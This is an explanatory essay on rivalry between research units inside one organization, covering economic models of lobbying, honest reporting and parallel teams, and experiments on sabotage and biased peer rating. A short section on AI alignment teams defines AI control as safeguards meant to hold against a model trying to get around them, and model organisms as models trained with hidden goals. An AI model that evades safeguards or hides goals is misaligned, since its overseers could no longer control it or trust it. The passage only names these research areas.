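# The costs of competition between research units of the same organization

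## What sibling research units compete for, and why organizations allow it

Large companies, government agencies and laboratories usually divide their research among several units, which often compete with one another for money, staff, the right to work on a promising problem, and credit if the work succeeds. Management scholars call this intrafirm competition. Some of it arises by accident, and some organizations set it up on purpose.

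A drug company's immunology group might be testing an antibody against Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, while its gastroenterology group tests a pill against the same disease. Both drugs' early results look fairly good, but the research board can pay for only one large trial next year. Each group knows this, and also knows things about its own drug that the board and the other group do not.

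The two groups in this invented example are sibling units, meaning that they belong to one organization, answer to the same leadership and draw on the same resources. Headquarters means whoever divides those resources, whether a corporate centre, a research board or the head of a laboratory. A unit's charter is the task, market or problem that the organization recognizes as the unit's responsibility. Crohn's disease is both an inflammatory disease and a bowel disease, so it falls within both groups' charters, and the groups can become rivals without anyone behaving badly.

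### Overlapping charters

The idea of a charter comes from research on companies with many divisions. In *The Evolution of Intracorporate Domains*, Galunic and Eisenhardt (1996) studied ten divisions of a large high-technology corporation over 18 months to find out how divisions lose their "turf". The reasons depended on the age of the business. Divisions starting a new core business lost it through a mixture of their own failure and competition from other divisions. Fast-growing divisions gave up side businesses to concentrate on the main one, and divisions in mature businesses shed even their core once their skills and culture no longer suited the industry. Rivalry between siblings therefore mattered most where the work was new. Research is nearly always new work, so research units probably resemble the start-up divisions, although the study covered only one corporation and a research group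 differs from a division with products to sell.

Birkinshaw and Lingblad (2005), in *Intrafirm Competition and Charter Evolution in the Multibusiness Firm*, define competition between units as the extent to which their charters overlap, as when two business units make competing products or two development groups try to solve the same technological problem. Under this definition, competition is a matter of degree, and an observer can identify it without asking whether anyone feels hostile. However, the definition excludes fights over a shared budget, which can be intense even between units with separate charters.

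Birkinshaw and Lingblad distinguish two forms of overlap between units. In a "dynamic community," the boundaries between charters change often. Overlap emerges because the environment is changing and units create strategic options, or several possible answers while nobody knows which one the company will need. In "coexistence," the boundaries stay more or less fixed and the overlap lasts. The company gains from economies of scope (the savings from running related activities in one company), and each unit serves a somewhat different part of the market.

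The same two projects could take either form, depending on the board's plans. If the board plans to back whichever Crohn's drug does better and close the other project, the company has a small dynamic community. If it plans to sell the antibody to severely ill patients and the pill to everyone else, the two groups coexist, and the board has no reason to pick a winner.

Birkinshaw and Lingblad expect more overlap between units where market signals are ambiguous and customers want varied products. They also expect more where units make their own decisions and have skills that transfer easily to a neighbouring unit's field. They expect less overlap where units have a strong sense of shared purpose, because units are then more willing to give up part of a charter when the firm as a whole would gain. These conditions concern where competition occurs, and they remark that the existing literature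 offers little insight into whether it benefits the firm.

Their framework suggests a partial answer, though this inference goes beyond what they claim. Overlap that exists because of uncertainty serves a purpose as long as the uncertainty lasts. In an earlier conference paper, *An Evolutionary Theory of Intra-Organisational Competition*, Lingblad and Birkinshaw (2001) argued that rivalry arises through internal variation in an uncertain environment and lasts until internal selection ends it. If headquarters delays that selection, or makes it but doesn't enforce it, the organization keeps paying for two attempts after the uncertainty is resolved.

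### What the units want

Charter overlap is only one source of rivalry. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Competition From the Inside Out* gives everyday examples of others: departments compete for budget, research teams compete to develop the next product by different technical routes, and individuals compete for praise and promotion. For research units, it helps to separate three things they compete for, because each gives them different reasons to help or obstruct one another.

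The most familiar things that sibling units compete for are internal resources such as money, staff, equipment and the attention of senior people. Economists call headquarters' allocation of money among its own units and projects an internal capital market. The total is more or less fixed within a budget year, so giving more to one unit leaves less for the others, even if their research has nothing in common. Some resources are also hard to split. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson studied IBM when the personal computer arrived and Microsoft when the web browser did. Both companies set up free-standing units for the new business, and both did very well at first. The serious costs came later, when the new businesses had grown and had to share key assets with the old ones. Separating units may therefore only postpone a conflict over something they both need.

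Units with secure budgets can still compete to solve the same technical problem. Only one solution will go into the product, and the unit whose solution is rejected may keep its funding for a while but lose its purpose. A unit's knowledge is also most useful to rivals working on the same problem. Learning about a failed experiment in the immunology group might save the gastroenterology group six months, but it wouldn't help a team working on migraine.

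Units also compete outside the organization, business units for customers and research units for publications, prizes and the regard of people they would like to hire. The total of these outside rewards is less fixed than that of inside ones, since two teams can both publish good papers, though only one can publish a given result first. The difference between inside and outside rewards mattered in Wenpin Tsai's survey of knowledge sharing among business units.

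### Four costs

The first cost is information hoarding, in which a unit withholds or delays knowledge that a sibling or headquarters could use. Suppose the immunology group discovers a blood marker that predicts which Crohn's patients will respond to treatment. The other group could use it to choose patients for its own trial, so the immunology group has a reason to withhold it until the board has met. The organization then loses the benefits of sharing, which according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Build Collaborative Advantage* include extra revenue from pooled expertise and new ideas from combining old ones.

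Duplication, in which two units do the same work, is wasteful only when the second attempt adds less than it costs. Testing both an antibody and a pill against one disease may be worth the money, but building the same laboratory model of an inflamed gut twice because neither group will lend its own probably is not.

Influence costs are the time and money that units spend trying to sway headquarters, plus the losses from the worse decisions that result. A McGraw Hill textbook glossary defines the term more narrowly, as the efficiency lost when people deliberately distort information for personal gain. The wider sense also includes honest lobbying. If both Crohn's groups spend the autumn polishing presentations for the board, the company loses an autumn of research even if every slide is accurate.

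Finally, units keep their own weak projects alive. The people who know most about a project often gain from delaying the termination decision, which is the choice to stop the project and free its resources. A manager's or researcher's private benefit, meaning what they gain from the project's survival apart from its value to the organization, includes a job, a team and a reputation. A sibling unit could make termination more or less likely. The rival group has a strong incentive to point out the pill's weaknesses to the board, but the pill's champions know that if they stop, the rival group gets the charter for Crohn's disease.

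These costs overlap because one can cause another. When a unit hides a bad result, it also makes its project look stronger than it is, and its sibling may repeat the experiment. Counting the same loss under all three headings would exaggerate the damage.

### Why headquarters allows it

The main argument for rival units is that they insure against technical uncertainty. When nobody can tell in advance whether an antibody or a pill will work, a company that funds both is more likely to end up with a drug. How much more likely depends on how differently the two attempts could fail. If both drugs are based on the same faulty assumption about the disease, the second gives little protection. Whether a second team is worth funding depends on its cost, the odds of success and the value of success.

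Rivalry may also make people work harder, and Samsung is the case management scholars know best. *Dynamic Capabilities at Samsung* (Song, Lee and Khanna, 2016) describes a business group that until 1993 relied mainly on cooperation among its companies. Some weaker companies survived by depending on stronger ones and did little to become competitive. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Samsung turned quickly towards internal competition. It introduced parallel development, in which more than one unit works towards the same product or technology, and dual sourcing, in which a division buys a component from an outside supplier as well as from a sister company. In 1998 it replaced pay and promotion by seniority with a system that rewarded performance.

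Samsung's later success in smartphones is more mixed evidence for internal competition than is often assumed. Song and colleagues credit a balance of competition and cooperation, and they warn that rivalry can produce duplicate investment and infighting. The company's first Galaxy S phone came out about six months after development began, a speed they attribute to a joint task force drawn from the phone division and the units that made its components. Their account rests largely on interviews with more than 80 senior executives, who were describing their own company's success, and there is no way to observe how Samsung would have done under the old system.

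The remaining argument is that a rival unit can challenge the established view. People who have built a career on one method are poor judges of whether it has little left to offer, and a sibling unit with a different method has the knowledge and the motive to point this out. Companies usually judge a new-technology project by its success in the market, and most such projects fail by that standard. *The Next Generation*, a field study of product development in high-technology firms, argues that these projects look different once one examines their effect on the development of the company's existing products. If that is right, treating the losing team's budget as pure duplication overstates the waste.

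*Competition From the Inside Out* blames a lack of healthy internal competition at NASA for a culture of groupthink in which engineers dismissed other methods of quality control and risk management. It attributes the loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia to the failures that followed, which is a lot to attribute to one cause. The article also reports a survey of more than 150 companies in which those that found internal competition harder to manage than external competition had 32% lower revenue growth over five years. But slow growth could just as well have made internal competition harder to manage.

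### Drug trials and alignment teams

Much of the best evidence on starting and stopping research comes from drug companies, because their projects pass through stages that outsiders can recognize. A large drug company typically divides its research among therapy-area groups, each responsible for a field of disease such as cancer, immunology or disorders of the nervous system. After laboratory and animal studies, a candidate drug enters trials in people:

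- Phase I tests safety and dosage, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs generally go straight to patients.
- Phase II looks for the first signs that the drug works, and for side effects, in up to a few hundred patients.
- Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and regulators rely heavily on the result when they decide on approval.

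Costs rise steeply from one phase to the next, so the end of each phase is a natural point to decide whether to terminate a project. Headquarters can compare what a group promised with the results of the last trial, and a researcher can later see which projects continued and which of those failed.

Alignment research has no such fixed sequence. Researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. An alignment team inside an AI company might train models in new ways, design tests for deception or other unwanted behaviour, or investigate why a model behaved as it did. This work requires engineers, access to the company's newest models and a lot of compute (processor time), which AI companies ration among their teams.

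Alignment researchers disagree about which methods will work, and their efforts fall into agendas, lines of research with their own methods and assumptions. Four of them are enough to show the range:

- Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to find out what it represents and how it arrives at its answers.
- Scalable oversight is the search for ways in which people can supervise work too difficult for them to judge unaided, for example by having one model criticize another's answer.
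- AI control means designing safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted permissions, that should hold even if a model is trying to get around them.
- Researchers who build model organisms deliberately train a model to have a known fault, such as a hidden goal, and then study the fault or test whether other methods can find it.

Two teams with different agendas may protect the organization if one of them fails, or they may be building the same tools under different names.

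There are several kinds of evidence on these questions, and none settles much alone. An economic model can show that a cost follows from stated assumptions, but not how large it is in any real company. Experiments can establish cause and effect, though usually among people who have little at stake and no shared history. Surveys and internal records describe real organizations, but the conditions that led headquarters to permit rivalry may also explain the results attributed to it. Drug-project records show what companies started and stopped, but seldom what managers privately believed at the time. Press reports about AI companies can reveal disputes that no official document mentions, often through people who took a side in them. Published alignment papers show where teams' work overlaps, but leave out most unpublished projects.

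## What economic models predict about lobbying, disclosure and duplication

Economists have modelled each of the four costs, but no single model covers them all. Two models of the same budget meeting can give opposite predictions because their assumptions differ about what managers want and what headquarters can observe, so it matters which assumptions fit a research organization.

### Why units lobby

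Milgrom and Roberts (1990) approached lobbying through the old puzzle of why one giant firm does not run the whole economy. If headquarters could intervene in its units only when that helped, a large firm should always do at least as well as the same units would as separate companies. They argue that headquarters can't be this selective. It would need to want to use its authority only when appropriate, and to be able to consider and reject a proposal without changing anyone's behaviour in the meantime. In practice, once employees know that headquarters can move money, some of them will work to get it moved and others to prevent that.

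Milgrom and Roberts also count an organization's defences against lobbying as influence costs. If a research board makes every group fill in the same 40-page form so that nobody gains from a slicker presentation, the hours spent on the form are an influence cost.

A standard contest model shows how large the waste could become. *Leveraging resistance to change and the skunk works model of innovation* (Fosfuri and Rønde, 2009) defines a contest as a situation in which participants spend money or effort to increase their chances of winning a prize. Suppose that n units lobby for shares of a discretionary budget D, and that headquarters divides it in proportion to how much each unit spends on lobbying. If one unit spends x and all the units together spend X, that unit receives Dx/X, for a net gain of Dx/X − x.

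The unit will keep increasing x until one more dollar of lobbying brings in exactly one more dollar of budget. That happens when D(X − x)/X² = 1. If the units are identical, X equals nx, and solving the equation gives x = (n − 1)D/n². The total for all units is (n − 1)D/n. For a budget of $10 million, the results are:

| Number of units | Each unit spends | All units spend | Each unit's gain after lobbying |
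|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| 3 | $2.2 million | $6.7 million | $1.1 million |
| 5 | $1.6 million | $8 million | $0.4 million |

Two units therefore use up half the value of the budget, and five use up 80% of it. Because the units are identical, each still receives the share it would have received without any lobbying. But a unit that stopped lobbying on its own would get nothing.

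No real company should expect to lose half its research budget this way. The calculation assumes that a dollar of budget is worth a dollar to the people lobbying for it, as if they could keep it. If a group's leaders would give up only 20 cents' worth of their own time and money for each extra dollar of research budget, the model predicts that two units will spend a total of $1 million on lobbying instead of $5 million. The model is more useful for showing that lobbying grows with the number of units, the amount of money open to argument, and how much each unit's leaders stand to gain.

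Milgrom and Roberts propose that headquarters reduce the amount of money open to argument. In the two-unit example, a rule that fixes $8 million of the budget in advance leaves only $2 million to fight over, and lobbying falls from $5 million to $1 million. However, headquarters must then forgo some interventions that would have helped. If the pill for Crohn's disease fails in March and its budget is fixed until December, headquarters can't move the money to the antibody group. Limits on discretion are easiest to justify for decisions that matter a great deal to the units but little to the organization, such as who moves into the new building. They are harder to justify for choosing which drug gets the large trial, because that choice matters greatly to both.

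*Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* (Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts, 1992) concludes that the prospect of decline and layoffs creates extra influence costs in organizations with several units, and uses this to help explain why firms tend to sell units that perform poorly. The prize in the contest can grow even while the budget shrinks, because people are fighting for their jobs as well as their budgets. A company can sell a struggling business, but it will find it harder to sell a research group whose work the rest of the company needs.

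### What headquarters can learn from lobbying

In the contest model, lobbying is pure waste because the units are identical and headquarters has nothing to learn from it. Real projects differ in quality, and their managers usually know more about them than headquarters does. *Designing Product Development Contracts in the Presence of Managerial Lobbying* (Bao, Shi and Kalra, 2022) studies a firm whose managers can exaggerate the quality of their projects while competing for funds, and finds that the firm can sometimes benefit from allowing this.

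Their result depends on how the firm pays its managers. A resource-based plan ties a manager's reward to how much the firm invests in the project, while a resource-decoupled plan gives the same reward however much the firm invests. Decoupling encourages the manager of the better project to exaggerate more, which makes that project stand out. Suppose an honest review would score the antibody 7 and the pill 6, a gap that a noisy process could miss. If the antibody group inflates its score by two points and the pill group by one, headquarters sees 9 against 7. The wider gap makes headquarters more likely to choose the right drug, even though both scores are wrong.

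Decoupling pay from resources has a drawback, because resource-based pay makes managers work harder once they have the money. A firm therefore has to weigh choosing projects more accurately against getting more effort from managers afterwards. The benefit of decoupling also disappears if managers of weak projects exaggerate just as much as managers of strong ones.

Giving the two groups different values in the contest shows when that might happen. Suppose that winning the whole $10 million is worth $10 million to the antibody group but only $5 million to the pill group. The antibody group then gets two-thirds of the budget, and the two groups together spend about $3.3 million on lobbying. If the antibody group cares more because its drug is better, lobbying has directed more money to the better drug. But the group may care more because it has no other project and would otherwise have to disband.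 In that case, headquarters has given two-thirds of the money to the group with the most to lose. The amount of lobbying is informative only to the extent that it reflects the quality of the project more than the private benefits of continuing it.

Some of the effort that goes into winning is useful in itself. In Fosfuri and Rønde's model, a research department develops a new technology. The production department would have to retrain if management adopted it, so it tries to improve the old one. Management then chooses the better technology. Fosfuri and Rønde cite DuPont in the 1950s, when researchers wanted to replace nylon with polyester in car tires. Engineers at the nylon plant improved their own technology as far as they could and convinced management that it would remain competitive, and the company shelved polyester.

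Fosfuri and Rønde find that a firm does best when the two departments are of similar strength, because a department that is sure to win or lose has little reason to try. They use timing to reconcile this result with influence-cost theory. Shortly before a decision, the technologies are mostly finished, so a department can only present its case well, whereas months earlier it can still improve the technology. If that is right, headquarters can turn some lobbying into research by announcing well in advance which test results will decide the matter and sticking to them.

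### Picking winners or supporting losers

Jeremy Stein's *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997) is the best-known economic argument for letting projects compete for a central budget. In his model, headquarters has too little money to fund every worthwhile project, but it can take money from one and give it to another. This reallocation, which he calls winner-picking, creates value even if headquarters cannot raise more money from investors.

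Suppose two projects each need $10 million and the board has only $10 million. Each project has an even chance of being good, with a return of $20 million, or poor, with a return of $8 million. A board that chooses at random can expect a return of $14 million. A board that can tell good from poor gets $20 million whenever at least one project is good, which happens three times in four, so knowing the projects' quality raises its expected return by $3 million, to $17 million.

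Winner-picking works in Stein's model because headquarters benefits from a larger and more profitable company and has useful information about which projects are better. Even if its bosses want to build an empire, they prefer to build it from good projects. In the model, project managers cannot interfere with the choice. Stein also argues that headquarters may do better with a small set of related projects, because errors in judging them tend to run in the same direction and leave the ranking unchanged. By this argument, a research board might choose better between two Crohn's drugs than between a Crohn's drug and a jet engine.

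In two later models, division managers have more ways to protect themselves, and headquarters can end up supporting the weaker division. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, Scharfstein and Stein (2000) assume that managers can spend time improving their bargaining position, for instance by looking for jobs elsewhere. A manager in a weak division gives up less by doing so, because an hour of ordinary work there produces less. Headquarters then has to offer that manager something to stay and cooperate.

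The chief executive could offer cash, in which case investment would not suffer. But Scharfstein and Stein assume that the executive in turn works for outside investors. The executive could have used the cash for other purposes, while a larger investment budget for the weak division comes mostly at the investors' expense. The executive therefore offers a larger budget instead of cash, so the weak division gets more than its prospects justify and the strong one gets less.

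In *The Cost of Diversity*, Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000) model divisions that can choose between a productive investment, whose proceeds other divisions may partly claim, and a less productive one, whose proceeds they can keep. Headquarters can't promise in advance how it will divide the proceeds. When the divisions are very unequal, the better-placed one stands to lose more from sharing. Headquarters can narrow the gap by moving money to the weaker division beforehand, which makes the productive investment more attractive. When the divisions are similar, headquarters moves money towards the better opportunities, as in Stein's model.

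The models' assumptions suggest where each problem would arise in a research organization. Scharfstein and Stein's mechanism should be stronger where the head of research has little freedom over salaries but a lot over headcount and equipment, because those are then the easiest things to give a discontented group leader. Rajan and colleagues' mechanism would apply where teams fear that a sibling team will take over their results, and so might build tools that only their own members can use, even if a shared tool would be more useful. Paying the group leader more would help with the first problem but not the second, which calls for a credible promise about who gets the credit.

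### Careful evaluation and honest reports

Stein's board knows something about the quality of its projects, but a real research board learns much of what it knows from the people running them. In *Resource Allocation Decisions under Imperfect Evaluation and Organizational Dynamics*, Schlapp, Oraiopoulos and Mak (2014) ask how to pay these people so that they evaluate their projects carefully and report the results honestly. They compare two drug companies. GlaxoSmithKline offered large rewards for advancing drugs from one's own research centre, which raised concerns about fierce competition between centres. Wyeth based bonuses on the performance of the whole research organization, and then worried that it was failing to reward exceptional teams.

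In the model, two managers each run one project, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Evaluating a project carefully takes personal effort, such as long hours of dull checks, and gives the manager a result that is correct with probability q. A careless evaluation takes no effort and is no better than a coin toss. Headquarters cannot see the effort or the result. Each manager then recommends the project or advises against it, and headquarters either splits its money between the two projects or gives it all to one.

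The following invented figures, in millions of dollars, satisfy the model's assumptions:

| | Half the money | All the money |
|---|---|---|
| Good project | 60 | 100 |
| Bad project | 10 | 15 |

Two good projects with half the money each are worth more (60 + 60 = 120) than one good project with all of it (100). But if only one project is good, headquarters should give it all the money, because splitting the money would produce a total of 70, with 60 from the good project and 10 from the bad one.

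Now suppose that careful evaluations are right 80% of the time, and that the pill's manager has received a bad result. If she reports it truthfully, the antibody will get all the money when its own result is good, and half of it otherwise. If she lies, the pill will get half the money when the antibody's result is good, and all of it otherwise. The lie raises the pill's expected value by $16 million and lowers the antibody's by $26.5 million. The company loses $10.5 million on balance, but the manager gains if her pay depends only on the pill.

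Schlapp and colleagues therefore give each manager a share in both projects. Her share in her own project rewards careful evaluation, because a credible good result attracts more money to it. Her share in the sibling's project rewards admitting a bad result. In this example, the manager earns at least as much by reporting honestly if her share in the sibling's project is at least 16/26.5, or about 60%, of her share in her own.

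If careful evaluation costs each manager $250,000, the optimal scheme gives a manager 3.9% of the value of her own project and 2.4% of the value of the sibling's. It also deducts a fixed amount from the bonus, limited so that total pay never falls below zero. If evaluations become 90% accurate, the shares fall to 2.9% and 1.3%. A manager who gets a bad result then has less to gain from winning money for her project, because it will almost certainly fail, so she needs a smaller incentive to report the result truthfully.

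As evaluation gets less reliable, the two shares move closer together. Schlapp and colleagues find that the shares should be equal below a level of precision that depends on the market values, so that managers care only about the total. They suggest that a company should stress shared rewards for very novel drugs, whose early results are hard to interpret, and individual rewards for "me-too" drugs, which work in ways researchers already understand.

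The scheme is expensive. Without careful evaluation, headquarters in this example would split its money and expect $70 million. Careful, honest evaluation raises the projects' value to $76.5 million, or $76 million after the managers' private costs. Headquarters keeps only about $72.4 million, because it has to pay the managers more than their costs to keep them diligent and honest. It would stop paying for careful evaluation if the private cost exceeded roughly $400,000 per manager, even though the company and its managers together would gain from it at a cost of up to $3.25 million per manager.

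When headquarters gives up on evaluation, it splits its money between the two projects. This is one reason Schlapp and colleagues predict that companies whose managers hold private information will fund too many products. Weak projects can also survive because nobody has paid to have them evaluated closely. Headquarters can also hire an outside evaluator who has no stake in the competition, and it may be right to do so even if the outsider's results are somewhat less accurate.

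Several of the model's simplifications matter for research units. The two projects start out identical and headquarters decides only once, whereas real projects differ and produce new results every few months. The model's managers can evaluate their projects but not improve them. A more serious limitation is that they care only about pay and effort. If headquarters could observe their effort, it could pay them a fixed salary and get honest reports without paying extra, because nobody would gain by lying. A real group leader on a fixed salary may still lie to save her team. Any such private benefit adds to the temptation to lie, and shared rewards would have to be larger to offset it.

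Shared rewards are less effective for a researcher who mainly wants to publish first, because a company can more easily give her 2% of the value of a sibling unit's drug than a share of the credit for that unit's discovery.

### When a second team pays

Richard Nelson's *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961) makes the classic case for funding rival teams as insurance. When early estimates of cost and performance are unreliable, an organization can benefit from starting several approaches, learning more about each, and choosing later. The argument is strongest when the early work is cheap compared with the later stages.

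A short calculation shows how much a second team adds. Suppose each team succeeds with probability p, a solution is worth V, and a second solution to the same problem adds nothing. One team alone has an expected value of pV. The chance that both teams succeed is p² + rp(1 − p), where r is the correlation between their results. At r = 0 the results are independent, and at r = 1 the teams always succeed or fail together.

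The chance that at least one team succeeds is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both do:

2p − p² − rp(1 − p) = p + p(1 − p)(1 − r)

The first p on the right is what one team would have achieved alone. The second team therefore adds p(1 − p)(1 − r)V.

Suppose that each team has a 30% chance of finding a solution, a solution is worth $100 million, and each team costs $15 million. If the two teams' outcomes are independent, the second team adds an expected $21 million, for a profit of $6 million. If their outcomes have a correlation of r, it adds 21(1 − r) million dollars, so it is profitable only if r is below about 0.29. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, it adds $10.5 million and loses $4.5 million. A third team would lose money even if all three were independent, because it would add only 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × $100 million, or $14.7 million.

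A second team adds the most value when each team's chance of success is one half, and less as that chance approaches zero or one. If each team were 90% likely to succeed, an independent second team would add only $9 million, because the first would rarely fail.

Headquarters can estimate p from experience, but r is much harder to judge, because teams with different equipment may still share a faulty assumption. The teams are the best people to ask, but both have a reason to exaggerate their differences, because a team that seems to duplicate the other is the obvious one to cut.

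Fosfuri and Rønde's model suggests that rivalry could also change which approaches the teams choose. When the research department expects a hard fight with production, it may limit itself to small improvements that disturb nobody. Their remedy is a "skunk works", a research team that management isolates from the rest of the organization, but it helps only if the researchers already want to do radical work. The model covers a contest between research and production, so two research teams might behave differently. But if both teams chose safe variations on the existing method, r would rise and there would be less reason to pay for two.

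All these figures assume that the teams run at the same time. If delay would do little harm, headquarters can start the second team only after the first has failed. The second team's chance of success is then p(1 − r), because the failure of a similar team is evidence that it will fail too. With the same numbers, the second attempt is worth starting if r is below 0.5. This limit is higher than 0.29 because headquarters no longer pays for a second team when the first succeeds.

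This plan depends on the first team admitting that it failed. If r is 0.6 and the first team's approach has failed, the second team has a 12% chance of success. Its work is then worth $12 million and costs $15 million, so headquarters should not start it. If the first team hides its failure, headquarters still believes that the second team has a 30% chance and approves the $15 million, for an expected loss of $3 million. If the approaches were identical, the whole $15 million would be wasted. Companies usually decide when to stop a drug project in the same way, by comparing its remaining costs with its revised prospects.

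If the two teams' outcomes are uncorrelated, hiding the first team's failure does not harm this decision, because the failure provides no information about the second team's chances. Disclosure is therefore most valuable between teams with similar methods, which also have the most reason not to disclose.

### Comparing units and merging them

Headquarters can compare its units without paying them to beat each other. Baumann, Eggers and Stieglitz, in *Regulating Organizational Search*, cite a finding that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies compare their units or managers competitively. People usually defend this practice by saying that it makes everyone work harder. Baumann and colleagues used a computer simulation to study how comparison changes what the units work on, and they removed any effect on effort by having every unit always work as hard as it could.

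A unit in the simulation can refine its current technology or search for a new one. It refines when its performance is above its target and searches when it falls short. In one version, the target is the unit's own past performance, and in the other, it comes from its siblings' performance. Comparison with siblings guarantees that at least one unit is above its target and another below, so the organization always has some units refining and others searching. It also keeps the leading unit from abandoning a good technology too soon, because a unit that has a bad year but still does better than its siblings keeps refining.

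Comparing units in this way improves overall performance when the environment changes slowly. In a fast-changing environment, the leading unit may stay satisfied because it is ahead of the other units, even as it falls behind the rest of the field. Comparison also helps less, or does harm, when resources are plentiful, the units have different tasks, or there are very few units. The benefit is largest when the units' products complement each other, because the units then tend to search and refine at the same times. It is smaller when their products compete.

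Two research teams working on rival solutions to one problem are therefore poor candidates for this kind of comparison, because there are only two of them, the organization will probably use one solution, and the field may be changing quickly. A laboratory with eight teams working on different parts of the same system is more likely to benefit. The simulation leaves out people who hide results or lobby for their budgets, so it tests whether comparison would direct research well if nobody did either.

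An organization can instead end the rivalry by merging the units' work. Dessein, Garicano and Gertner (2010) modelled what a company loses when it makes a similar change. The company in their model makes two products, each of which needs manufacturing and marketing. It can give each product its own manufacturing manager or have one manager run manufacturing for both. Only the single manager can standardize production, which saves money but makes each product less suited to its market.

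Suppose the two Crohn's groups replace their separate laboratory models of the inflamed gut with a shared one. This would save $4 million, but the antibody group would lose $500,000 worth of useful data and the pill group would lose $3 million worth. The company should share the model, because the total loss of $3.5 million is less than the saving. But if the person who runs the shared laboratory is rewarded for low costs, they would want to share the model even if the loss were $6 million. If the pill group had a veto, it would block sharing even at a loss of $3.5 million.

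Dessein and colleagues find that the company has to make the shared manager partly responsible for the results of both products and tie the manager's pay less closely to performance. The manager then makes better decisions about what to share but puts in less effort. In their model, effort is always lower than it would be if the company kept the activities separate. If the product managers have private information about the harm from standardization, the company must also tie their pay less closely to performance, because otherwise they will exaggerate the harm to protect their independence.

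The loss of effort matters less where performance is hard to measure, since the company couldn't have rewarded it strongly anyway. For this reason, Dessein and colleagues list research and development among the activities that a merged company should centralize. The argument applies to rival research units only by analogy, because the two products in the model are not competing for the same charter. It also concerns effort that the company pays for, whereas researchers who work hard to be first to a discovery may slow down when a merger removes their rival, even if their bonuses were never large.

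Merging sibling research units can also remove the second attempt at a problem. In the earlier example, two independent teams cost $30 million and together have a 51% chance of finding a solution. If headquarters merges them into one $15 million team with a single approach, the chance falls to 30%. The company saves $15 million but loses $21 million in expected value. Merging only their laboratories and tools would avoid most of that loss, provided that the shared tools do not push both teams towards the same approach.

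## Experiments on sabotage, withheld knowledge and project selection

In the contest model, a unit can improve its chances only by promoting itself. Real units can also gain by harming a rival, which economists call sabotage. It includes refusing to help, passing on misleading information, concealing useful results and breaking a rival's tools. People usually hide sabotage, but in an experiment researchers can record every harmful act and see how the amount of sabotage changes with the incentives.

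### Why a prize for coming first rewards harm

*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) starts from a model of three workers, in which the one with the highest output is paid Δ more than the other two. A worker's output is their own effort, plus or minus some luck, minus the damage done by the two rivals. Since only relative output determines who wins, destroying one unit of each rival's output helps a worker win as much as producing one more unit does.

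Luck in the model can add or subtract up to 60 units. If all three workers behave alike, one more unit of effort or of sabotage raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/120. Effort e costs the worker e²/70, and sabotage s costs s²/20. Sabotage is more expensive because the worker has to conceal it. Each worker increases both until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

2e/70 = Δ/120, so e = 7Δ/24

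2s/20 = Δ/120, so s = Δ/12

If the winner receives 96 more than the losers, each worker chooses 28 units of effort and 8 of sabotage. The two rivals' sabotage destroys 16 units of each worker's output, leaving an average of 12. If sabotage cost the same as effort, each worker would choose 28 units of both, and the three would destroy twice as much as they produced.

Harbring and Irlenbusch tested the model with 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt, who played in groups of four for 30 rounds. One student in each group acted as the employer and set the total pay and the size of the prize. The other three chose how much effort and sabotage to exert. Both increased with the prize, though less steeply than the model predicts. Compared with equal pay, the largest prize raised effort by about 21 units and sabotage by about 8. Because each unit of sabotage reduced the output of two rivals, total output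 rose by less than 5 units, an increase that could have been due to chance. The employers chose the prizes themselves, so groups with large prizes may also have differed in other ways.

More generous total pay raised effort by about 9 units but left sabotage unchanged. Harbring and Irlenbusch's explanation is that grateful workers repay the employer by working harder, which also improves their chance of winning, but not by giving up sabotage, which would reduce it. If research units respond in the same way, a larger budget will not stop them from obstructing each other as long as the winning unit still gets more than the rest.

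Players did less harm when the instructions described the situation as a workplace and called sabotage by its name than in the basic version, which used neutral labels for everything. They also did less harm in a third version, which let all four players exchange text messages.

| Version | Average effort | Average sabotage | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels | 34.3 | 9.5 | 15.4 |
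| Workplace terms, including "sabotage" | 35.0 | 7.1 | 20.8 |
| Text messages | 43.6 | 4.4 | 34.7 |

Communication helped partly because it led many groups to abandon the tournament. Employers who could exchange messages with their workers chose equal pay in 60% of rounds, compared with 29% in the basic version, and the workers responded with high effort. The benefits of communication disappeared in the last round, when nobody had a future relationship to protect. In another version that made sabotage impossible, employers offered a prize in about 85% of rounds, up from 59%.

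### When rivals judge each other's work

A research board may ask one unit to review another's work because few other people understand it. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) examined what happens when people competing for a prize also judge each other in *Tournaments and Office Politics*. They had 160 students, in groups of eight, spend 30 minutes preparing letters to candidates for a job in an economics department. Each letter took 60 to 90 seconds. The students addressed the envelopes by hand, so quality was partly a matter of opinion.

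Afterwards, the students counted the envelopes in each other's boxes and rated the quality of one envelope from each box on a scale from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same. Carpenter and colleagues also hired a US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the result, to provide a count and rating.

All the students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Some groups had no prize. In others, the student with the highest adjusted output won an extra $25, and only the supervisor's assessment counted. A third set of groups had the same prize, but pay depended on the average assessment by the supervisor and the seven rivals, so students could improve their own chances of winning by marking the others down.

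| Average per student | No prize | Prize, supervisor judges | Prize, rivals also judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes finished | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted by the letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted by the other students | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The prize raised output by about 8% when only the supervisor judged. When rivals' judgments also counted, students finished about 10% fewer envelopes than students with no prize, and the quality was slightly lower. Their rivals credited them with two fewer adjusted envelopes than the letter carrier did.

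Students undercounted the work of their more productive rivals the most. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that if a student finished four envelopes more than a rival, the rival would report a lead of only three. In nine cases, a student reported that a rival had produced nothing. Students also marked each other down by almost one envelope when there was a prize but their ratings had no effect on pay. The evidence for this is weaker, but it suggests that competition can make people judge each other less generously even when they have nothing to gain.

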